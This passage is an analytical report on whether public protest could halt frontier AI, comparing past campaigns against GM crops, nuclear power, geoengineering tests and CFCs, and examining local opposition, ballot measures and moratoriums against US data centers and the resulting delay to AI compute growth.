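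The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) products. A WTO panel confirmed that the moratorium had existed and found that none of the national bans it reviewed was based on a proper risk assessment, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. By the time the complainants won in 2006, the EU had resumed approvals, and the Commission dismissed the ruling as obsolete.

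The moratorium ended, but farmers in most of Europe still do not grow GM crops. In 2018 only Spain and Portugal planted any, about 120,000 hectares of a single type of maize, compared with 75 million hectares of GM crops in the United States. European livestock still eat large quantities of imported GM soy, and American companies went on developing new varieties throughout the moratorium. International groups tried to carry their campaign to the United States from 1999, but Seifert reports that it never had a comparable political effect there. The campaign won only a regional ban on use, whereas a halt to more capable AI would also require stopping research in other regions.

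Even so, the campaigners won that ban with few resources. Harrison found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people against GM food in the late 1990s, while Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. The campaigners did well to concentrate on supermarkets. Customers saw no benefit in GM ingredients, so a chain lost almost nothing by dropping them but risked appearing on a Greenpeace blacklist if it kept them. The campaigners also acted early. Monica Holbach of Greenpeace told Smith (2006), a reporter for the newspaper European Voice, that GM crops were a danger Europe could still avoid, unlike climate change, which was "simply there".

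Europe has since relaxed its rules for a newer technology, gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM laws covered gene editing, but the EU changed the law in June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the new regulation keeps the more heavily altered gene-edited plants under the GM rules. Plants whose few changes could have come about through conventional breeding will count as conventional, unless breeders have engineered them to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The restrictions of the late 1990s therefore still apply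 to the GM crops that prompted them, but many gene-edited plants will be exempt.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany's anti-nuclear movement took much longer to win, and it had to close an industry that already supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. In 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the utility never built it. Huge protests against a reactor at Brokdorf began the next year. Anti-nuclear activists helped found the Green Party in 1980. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster turned public opinion against nuclear power, but the conservative government refused to phase it out, as Deutschlandmuseum's *The end of nuclear power* recounts.

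The Greens won only 6.7 percent of the vote in 1998, but the Social Democrats needed a coalition partner, and the two parties agreed to end nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany* describes long negotiations in which the Greens threatened to curtail the utilities' licenses without compensation. The utilities accepted a compromise in June 2000. A 2002 law banned new reactors and set a fixed amount of electricity for each existing one to produce before closing. Two small plants shut under this law, in 2003 and 2005.

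In 2010 Angela Merkel's new coalition of conservatives and free-market liberals extended the life of Germany's remaining 17 reactors by 8 to 14 years. About 40,000 people protested in Berlin, according to *Germany's Nuclear Phaseout* by The Climate Bridge. The extension became law in December. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

Merkel suspended the extension within days and ordered the oldest reactors offline. On March 26, more than 200,000 people marched against nuclear power in four German cities. The next day, voters in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953, put the Greens in a position to lead the state. An ethics commission that Merkel had appointed recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and parliament agreed by a large majority. Eight reactors closed for good in August 2011 and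 three more at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close a year later, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut Germany's gas supply, Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them run until April 15, 2023.

Merkel changed course in March 2011 because of Fukushima, but the French and British governments kept their reactors after the same disaster. Germany had a party built around opposition to nuclear power, a recent phase-out law to return to, and a public that already leaned against the technology. Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power* argues that the exit came out of the activism of the 1970s, which involved physicists and other experts, and had nothing to do with panic over Japan. That probably goes too far, since Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier. The movement had created the conditions in which a disaster abroad could lead Germany to close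 its reactors.

Germany's nuclear exit has lasted so far. In March 2026 the current chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed with the president of the European Commission that it had been a strategic mistake but called it "irreversible", according to Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026). Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) notes that members of his own party disputed this.

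In June a group of former nuclear plant managers asked the German government to restart the country's reactors. The report they relied on concluded that up to 14 could run again, and that for several more years owners could still restore even extensively dismantled ones (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). The managers conceded that under current rules the plants' owners have no interest in restarting them. Other countries have reversed course more formally. Belgium, for example, repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

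Dismantling reactors helps make Germany's exit from nuclear power permanent, because it makes a restart slower and more expensive. A halt to frontier AI would be easier to reverse. A company that stopped training could start again in days if it still had its chips and staff, and its rivals would keep learning from any research it had already published.

### Canceled experiments and a canceled airliner

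GM crops and nuclear power were already on the market when their opponents won, but campaigners have also stopped projects before the first test. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere. A Harvard team planned a small outdoor experiment called SCoPEx, and in 2021 it wanted to test the experiment's balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, and several Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. They warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and create "moral hazard", meaning that the prospect of a cheap fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions. At the end of March, the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and the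 balloon never flew. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

SPICE, an earlier British project, planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometer up. It became public in September 2011, and more than 50 organizations eventually signed an open letter against it. The researchers called off the test in the spring of 2012, but Matthew Watson, the lead scientist, attributed the decision to a conflict of interest, because some of the people involved had applied for a patent on a related balloon.

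These projects were easier to stop than a company's would be, because universities care about their reputations and neither team had anything to sell. Future projects may be harder to stop. Stardust, an Israeli-American company that wants to sell solar geoengineering to governments, raised $60 million in 2025.

The US government paid for most of the development of the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner. Residents' groups objected to sonic booms, and more than 30 environmental, labor and consumer organizations lobbied Congress to end the program. The Senate ended it in March 1971, after it had cost about $1 billion. Harrison thinks other causes may have mattered more than the protests, because the aircraft was also over budget and had serious technical problems. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers until 2003. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights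 over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because governments consider them vital to national survival. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and exploded hundreds there. After radioactive gas leaked from underground tests in February 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named partly after the American test site in solidarity with protesters there. The authorities canceled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the last test at Semipalatinsk took place that October. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, closed the site in August 1991 and credited the movement.

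By then the Soviet Union was allowing protests it would have crushed a decade earlier. It could also still test nuclear weapons elsewhere, and did so once more, in October 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Kazakhstan later gave up the warheads it inherited when the Soviet Union broke up, and the last of them left in 1995. American money and technical help contributed heavily to that decision.

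Sweden worked on a nuclear bomb after the Second World War and by the late 1950s had most of what it needed to build one. It formally gave up the effort in 1968 and has kept to that decision for more than half a century. Swedish opinion had swung from support to widespread opposition, and groups such as the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs encouraged the shift. The governing Social Democrats were badly split, and a decision to build the bomb might have broken up the party. But cost and strategy also counted against the bomb. It would have taken money from the welfare state, and a small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war without doing much to deter one.

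The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s had wide support but never achieved its goal of getting the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, voters in nine states passed freeze referendums that year, and the House of Representatives adopted a weakened freeze resolution in 1983. President Reagan had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he began telling them "I'm with you". In late 1983 he told the secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

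The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons during the freeze campaign, and voters re-elected Reagan in a landslide in 1984. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted to cut military spending. The treaty collapsed in 2019. The campaign is a discouraging precedent for a movement that wants to halt AI, because it won over much of the public and changed how the president talked, but the arms race went on for years.

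### CFCs

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best example of a restraint that became global and lasted. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicized the danger, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production. A 1990 amendment required developed countries to end production by 2000. Every country has since joined the protocol. Scientists detected illegal production in China in 2018, but emissions fell again soon after they reported it.

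Protest was only part of this. Friends of the Earth ran a consumer boycott in Britain, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits, perhaps because it expected to earn more from CFC replacements. The United States also had a selfish reason to act. A government analysis estimated that the protocol would bring Americans about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States would therefore have gained even if no other country had complied.

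### The machine breakers

Looking only at successful protests overstates what protest can do. The most famous failure began in March 1811, when textile workers in Arnold, near Nottingham, broke into a manufacturer's shop and smashed the knitting frames. They and their imitators called themselves Luddites, after Ned Ludd, a mythical apprentice. They destroyed up to £10,000 worth of frames in the first year, according to *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025). They also wrote threatening letters and tried to negotiate, because they objected less to the machines than to employers who used them to cut wages and replace skilled workers.

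The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, recruited thousands of informers and made machine breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 a court in York sentenced 17 Luddites to hang. In the last major attack, in 1816, a gang wrecked more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon. According to DJangi, Britain had 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 and 7,000 around 1860.

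Farm laborers in southern England began a second wave of machine breaking in 1830. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had kept them employed through the winter until farmers bought machines to do it. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to identify parishes with threshing machines, and found that these parishes had more riots. To test whether the machines were the cause, they used differences in soil, since heavy soils suited wheat, the easiest crop to thresh by machine. The machines' effect on rioting was weaker where laborers could find other work, and stronger where landowners had recently enclosed the common land. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also be less likely to revolt if they can find new ones.

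The courts sentenced 252 of the rioters to death, though most were not hanged, and transported hundreds more to Australia. But the riots may have partly succeeded. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose *Captain Swing* (1969) is the standard history, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for many years. They judged the laborers the most effective machine breakers of the century. Labor was so cheap that farmers had never gained much from the machines, so it took relatively little intimidation to make farmers give them up.

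### How much difference protest made

Harrison estimates the counterfactual effect of protest by comparing the chance of an event with the protests to the chance without them. If a government had a 20 percent chance of banning a product without protests and a 60 percent chance with them, the effect would be 40 percentage points. Harrison originally treated events that had occurred as if the protests had made them certain, but changed the definition after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been inevitable.

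| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of protesters' effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate targets in 2019, after protests by the group Extinction Rebellion | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn toward arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the 1970s | 5–25 |
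| The arms treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build a bomb | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These numbers are one person's judgments. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases, and has taken part in protests against AI. The estimates also depend on what counts as a protest. The figure for Germany seems reasonable for the marches of 2011, when Fukushima alone might have been enough to change Merkel's mind, but low for the whole movement since the 1970s, without which there would probably have been no Green Party to put pressure on her. Still, the pattern in the table is plausible. The two highest estimates are for climate targets, which a government can announce without closing any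 power stations, and for a university balloon flight, while the lowest are for decisions about bombs and treaties.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI and whose opponents might have made a difference, so the list can't show how often opponents win. The same is true of 2022 research by Joanna Redden and colleagues, which described 61 automated decision systems that Western governments had canceled, including some for detecting welfare fraud. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to list every organized campaign against a technology, including the many that nobody remembers, and count the victories. Chenoweth and Stephan did something like this for campaigns against governments, but nobody seems to have done it for technologies.

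Hindsight can also bias the record in the other direction. When a campaign succeeds early, the technology never becomes important, and later it looks like a bad idea that would have failed anyway. Airlines had reserved more than a hundred Boeing 2707s, though the plane now seems an obvious waste of money. These successful campaigns also tend to be short and leave few records, while a losing campaign can go on for decades. The Luddites are much more famous than the people who stopped SPICE. These biases need not cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger.

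### How AI compares

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because finding out why a policy would not transfer also teaches something. This responds to critics, who often object that AI is too different from earlier technologies for such analogies to work. The table compares several of the cases on conditions that seem to have helped or hindered opponents.

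| Technology | Stage when opponents won | Builders | Visible harm | Substitutes | Profits at stake | Allies in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | On sale, little planted | A few companies | None shown, but food scares nearby | Ordinary crops | Large | Green parties, several national governments |
| German nuclear power | Mature | Four utilities | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Large | Greens, Social Democrats |
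| SCoPEx and SPICE | Before the first test | University teams | None | Other ways to fight climate change | Almost none | Hardly needed |
| Semipalatinsk tests | In use for 40 years | One state | Fallout, radioactive leaks | Another test site | None | Kazakhstan's leaders |
| CFCs | Mature | A few chemical companies | Ozone hole | Other chemicals | Moderate | US environmental officials and diplomats |
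| Boeing 2707 | Before the first flight | One company with state money | Sonic booms | Slower jets | Doubtful | Senators |
| Frontier AI | Current models on sale, superintelligence not yet built | A few companies, in rival countries | Some harms, no catastrophe | Current AI for many uses | Enormous | More for safety rules than for a halt |

AI's opponents need to win before superintelligence exists, as the opponents of SCoPEx and the Boeing 2707 won before the first flight. With CFCs, governments could wait until the damage appeared and still repair most of it. But SCoPEx and the Boeing 2707 had no paying customers, whereas frontier AI companies earn money from their current models and spend it on the next ones. Opponents therefore face a mature industry while its most dangerous product is still in development.

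The small number of AI builders helps campaigners because they know whom to pressure, as it did against DuPont and Monsanto. Germany could close its reactors whatever France did, and Austria could keep GM maize out of its own fields, but a country that stopped its own frontier AI project would still be exposed to a superintelligence that someone else built.

Opposition may not need a catastrophe to succeed. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep turned Europeans against GM crops, which had caused no disaster comparable to Fukushima. But in the campaigns against both GM crops and German nuclear power, organizations had spent years preparing before the decisive event, so they could explain it to the public and tell people what to demand. Existing groups that oppose frontier AI may therefore be more important than their turnout suggests, if they survive until such an event.

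The lack of a substitute for AI is less of an obstacle for its opponents than it first appears. A ban on GM ingredients took away nothing shoppers valued, while hundreds of millions of people like using chatbots. But a halt would leave those chatbots running, and most users would notice only that theirs stopped improving so often, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The AI companies are the ones without a substitute. DuPont could sell other chemicals and the German utilities could burn coal, but a company whose investors expect superintelligence has nothing comparable to offer them.

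In nearly every case where opponents beat a large industry or an army, they had allies inside a government. In 2023 Harrison considered the lack of such allies the main obstacle for protesters who wanted a pause in AI. Politicians and even some company leaders have since called for restrictions or a slower pace. The German Greens went further and made ending nuclear power a condition of joining a government. No party with comparable bargaining power has yet set a similar condition for frontier AI.

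### Whether too much money is at stake

One of Harrison's critics objected that no earlier opponents had faced corporations willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments did not see the earlier technologies as uniquely important for competing with other countries. Harrison replied that the 2010 extension of German reactor lives was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies, and that the companies still lost. One of them, the Swedish utility Vattenfall, sued Germany for €4.7 billion. In 2023, Harrison also thought that the biotechnology companies of the 1990s had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending.

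The reply shows that a very profitable industry can lose, but the German companies had less at stake than the €73 billion figure suggests. The extension had been law for only a few months, and before it the utilities had operated for eight years under a phase-out they had agreed to. They could also go on selling electricity from other sources, and in 2021 the government settled their claims for about €2.4 billion. Even the full €73 billion, spread over many years, is small compared with AI's capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year. The comparison of lobbies is also out of date. Investors valued Anthropic at about $5 billion when Harrison wrote, and Epoch AI estimates that the company spent almost twice that in 2025 alone.

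Harrison has a somewhat better answer on national competition. Some Swedish politicians considered the bomb essential to their country's defense, and some of Reagan's advisers opposed arms control on security grounds, but neither group got its way. But Sweden gave up the bomb after its leaders concluded that having one could make the country less safe. Opponents of frontier AI would have to persuade a government that superintelligence could do the same, while many of its advisers argued that coming second was the greater danger.

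## Local fights over data centers

Buildings are the part of an AI project most exposed to public opposition, partly because a town council can reject a data center without having any view on superintelligence. A company can recruit engineers from anywhere and copy its software in minutes, but a data center needs a particular piece of land, permits, a very large grid connection and usually a supply of cooling water. In the United States, local governments issue most of the permits, so residents can put pressure on officials who live nearby and need their votes. Even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks these disputes across the country.

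### How a site wins approval

Zoning rules determine what people may build on each piece of land. If the rules already allow a data center, the developer can build "by right", and no elected official has to vote on it. Otherwise the developer must ask the town or county to rezone the land or grant a special permit, and residents can speak at public hearings. The table shows the usual stages of a project, with examples from Data Center Watch's first report.

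| Stage | Who decides | What residents can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the land | Developer and landowner | Very little, since they seldom know about it | |
| Planning hearing | A planning or zoning commission, which often only advises | Testify, write letters, sign petitions | Fort Worth's commission narrowly opposed a $750 million campus in July 2024 |
| Rezoning vote | Elected council or county board | Lobby the members | Fort Worth's council approved the same campus two months later |
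| Power supply | The utility and state regulators | Object to substations, power lines and gas turbines | A project in Alexandria, Virginia, won county approval but still needed the state's permission for a substation |
| Lawsuits | Judges | Challenge the permits | A court stalled Amazon's data center in Warrenton, Virginia, for at least a year |
| Elections | Voters | Replace the officials who said yes | Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in 2023, and the new board canceled the project |

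Residents probably have the most influence just before the rezoning vote, when the council can still refuse without breaking a contract. Many have learned to use that influence. Andy Cvengros of the property company JLL told Fortune (2026) that in seven or eight recent deals, opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs.

Local fights often start late because developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. An official who signs can discuss land, water and tax breaks with a company for months but can't tell voters which company it is. Developers want secrecy so that landowners don't raise their prices and competitors don't learn their plans. Residents may not hear about the project until the council has to announce a hearing, and even then they may not know who is behind it. Opponents of a $12 billion proposal in Culpeper County, Virginia, had only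 reports that the eventual user might be Google or Meta. Some states have begun to restrict these agreements, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

Secrecy can also anger people. In Michigan, developers withdrew a $1 billion proposal after months of complaints about water, the electricity grid and the lack of transparency (Latitude Media, 2026). A local official linked the project to Meta.

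Opponents in Peculiar, Missouri, blocked a $1.5 billion data center park in about four months. By June 2024 a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar was campaigning against the project, which Diode Ventures had proposed. The group's members worried about noise, the look of the buildings and their home values. In August the city's elected Board of Aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning committee. On October 3 the planning commission announced an ordinance that would remove data centers from the city's zoning rules two weeks later. This blocked data centers by Diode or any other developer, but only within Peculiar.

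### Blocked, delayed and canceled projects

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if a lawsuit, a longer review or strong opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. If the developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. But if the developer proposes a similar project on a different site nearby, Data Center Watch counts that as a new project, and the old one stays blocked.

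| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $152–156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and from Fortune (2026). The *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both totals for the year, and Fortune gives the number of projects. The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

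Of the first $64 billion, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed, though headlines often describe both as blocked. The free summaries of later quarters do not separate the two. The $18 billion is also misleading, because $14 billion of it was for a single project near Phoenix, Arizona, which the developer, Tract, withdrew in May 2024. In August Tract announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Without the withdrawn project, the blocked total falls to about $4 billion, or 6 percent of the $64 billion.

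The $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, also dominates the delayed total. Residents fought it with at least three lawsuits, and Compass, one of its two developers, has since withdrawn (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). A delay like this can eventually kill a project. Other delays are short. A data center in Santa Clara, California, was delayed for five months before the city council overruled its planning commission.

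Local opposition is only one reason data center projects are blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch warns against blaming it alone, since utilities, regulations and the market also hold projects up. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, points out that the permitting process or a change in the rules caused many of the delays.

Counts of outright cancellations are smaller but easier to interpret. The news site Heatmap found that local opposition led to two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company with its own tracker, counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that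 quarter at $64 billion, which matches Data Center Watch's first total only by coincidence.

The opposition has also spread. Data Center Watch identified 142 opposition groups in 24 states in its first report, and by mid-2026 it knew of 843 in 49 states, all but Hawaii. An online petition against a proposed data center in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, though people could sign it from anywhere.

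### Polls, votes and moratoriums

Americans have turned against data centers near their homes. In late 2025 an Ipsos survey found that nearly half of them didn't want one nearby, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. Within months Gallup found that 71 percent opposed an AI data center in their area. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported a later survey that put opposition at 59 percent. Opposition to a local data center is still much more common than support for a halt to powerful AI, which three in ten adults chose in Quinnipiac's poll.

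On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centers won nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. The other places voted either to ban data centers or to stop planned ones. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters in these contests rejected data center development, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) called Ohio the center of the movement.

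The vote shows that opposition to data centers holds up in a real election, in which people have to turn out and the industry can campaign. Opponents of superintelligence have no comparable result. The vote doesn't show that 77 percent of the country would agree, because citizens collect signatures for a ballot measure in towns where they are already angry and expect to win.

A few state governments have acted too. Maine nearly became the first state to stop data center construction, but its governor vetoed the moratorium in April 2026. New York then became the first by imposing a year-long moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that companies such as Amazon and Google use. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects that need a lot of electricity and a pause in connecting new data centers to the grid on August 3, according to Gaus (2026) in *Data Center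 Backlash Comes to Texas*. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, but Congress has not passed one.

All these measures restrict construction and leave AI research legal, and some apply where little or no construction was planned. Maine had less than 5 megawatts of data centers on the way, by Knuhtsen and colleagues' count, and the four Indiana counties they list with moratoriums had no data centers at all. But their article appeared before the orders in New York and Texas, and developers do want to build in Texas. In April 2026 the state's grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, most of them from data centers, while demand in the state has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. Many of those requests were speculative, and a pause may only clear out the weakest ones.

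Local moratoriums in places without a data center may also matter more in future, because each one removes a place where a developer who loses elsewhere might have gone. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data center construction for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, though neither county faced a specific proposal.

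### Delays during a building boom

Early in the year, Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the large data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 would be late. About 140 projects totaling at least 16 gigawatts were due, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. Another 11 gigawatts had only been announced, and a large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. The causes included local opposition and shortages of power and equipment, but Sightline did not estimate how much of the delay each caused. At that point it knew of only nine cancellations.

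Sightline also expected 2026 to set a record. Nearly 6 gigawatts had come online in 2025, itself a record year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 were late, the other 8 would still exceed the 2025 total. Later reports were consistent with this growth. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, used the property company's figures to report that only 1.4 percent of data center space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. That fall, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the cancellations and moratoriums but found that developers were still starting more and more projects.

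Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis think even Sightline's prediction of delays is badly exaggerated. They argue that it relies on announcements, many of them by inexperienced developers with no customer, financing or equipment on order. For example, a developer in Texas advertised a 5-gigawatt campus that would start opening in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work. They conclude from such images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Their own forecast of how much the big technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent during six months of headlines about cancellations.

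SemiAnalysis sells this forecast to investors, so its staff have a reason to ridicule the free alternatives. But their explanation fits the other evidence. Opponents often defeat a project that is still only a proposal, but they seldom stop one that already has land, power and money.

Local fights over data centers sometimes slow a powerful AI project. Oracle and STACK Infrastructure are developing Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI began with Oracle and SoftBank. The developers planned to generate their own electricity from gas. In March 2026 state officials, who had received about 7,155 public comments, postponed their decision on the air permits and ordered a hearing. The same month, the state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. Oracle gave up on gas turbines in April and applied to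 use fuel cells, which pollute less but still need the gas. Federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline in May.

Oracle told investors in June that the Stargate campus would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to get its first power in 2029. They say organized opposition slowed every step, but the developers had also chosen a plan that depended on an unbuilt pipeline and on keeping emissions just under a legal limit. This delay of about two years is probably the most that local opponents have achieved against a site meant for frontier AI, and OpenAI has other sites.

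### Where the blocked projects went

Many blocked projects come back in another form. Tract moved to a site near an airport. DC Blox withdrew its plan for a data center near Richmond, Virginia, after officials put off a decision. Three months later it returned with a building a third of the size, on a part of the same property that needed no rezoning. But Provident Realty Advisors, which withdrew from Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024, met the same resistance in neighboring Burns Harbor and withdrew from there in October.

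Large companies prepare for refusals by buying or reserving more land than they need. Latitude Media describes developers who announce several projects at once to see which gets its permits and power first. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers who expect to lose increasingly withdraw before the vote, because a formal rejection would give opponents in other counties something to cite. They then look for a friendlier county or for old industrial land, where they need fewer approvals. Elon Musk's xAI avoided much of the usual process in Memphis by putting its first Colossus data center in an existing warehouse.

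A developer can sometimes build even in a place that refused the project. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after a local vote against it. The developer had sued the township, which settled.

Nobody seems to have tracked every blocked project to find out how much of the capacity was built elsewhere, including abroad. Construction is at a record level, which suggests that much of it was, or that other developers built in its place. But relocating is getting harder. With so little vacant space, a company that loses a site can't simply rent another, and the next county may already have an opposition group when the developer arrives. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, wrote in September that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even high-profile projects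 by big technology companies.

### How much time a lost site buys

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what these losses do to AI development as a whole. Suppose that total compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, and that opponents permanently remove a share *f* of it. The developers are left with 1 − *f* of the compute they would have had. They catch up with where they would have been today after *t* years, when growth has made up the difference and (1 − *f*) × *g*ᵗ = 1. Solving for *t* gives

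*t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute triples every year and opponents remove 30 percent of it, the delay is about four months. The actual growth rate seems to be a little higher. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the world's AI compute had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which shortens the delay to three and a half months.

| Share of compute lost for good | Delay if compute grows 3.3-fold a year | Delay if it only doubles |
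|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8 days | 13 days |
| 10% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 30% | 3½ months | 6 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 1 year |
| 90% | 1 year 11 months | 3 years 4 months |

Opponents have so far blocked much less than 30 percent of planned capacity. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have had at least 4.7 gigawatts of capacity, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Sightline was tracking 190 gigawatts of large projects announced since 2024, so the cancellations amounted to about 2.5 percent, or a delay of eight days. Most of the 190 gigawatts may never be built. If only a quarter of it would be, but all the canceled projects would have been, the share rises to about 10 percent and the delay to a month.

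Relocation reduces these delays because *f* includes only capacity that nobody replaces. If opponents stop 30 percent of the planned compute and developers rebuild four-fifths of it elsewhere, the permanent loss is 6 percent, which delays the industry by less than three weeks. The replacements open late, so the shortage is worse for a year or two. But a company short of chips will probably raise prices or limit free use of its chatbots before it cancels training its next model.

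The formula would underestimate the effect of a movement strong enough to slow the growth of compute. If moratoriums spread until compute only doubled each year, a tenfold increase would take about three years and four months, compared with one year and eleven months at the present rate. This delay of nearly a year and a half would keep getting longer for as long as the restrictions lasted. State or national limits on new construction could slow growth this much, but canceling one site at a time probably could not.

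### What would satisfy the opponents

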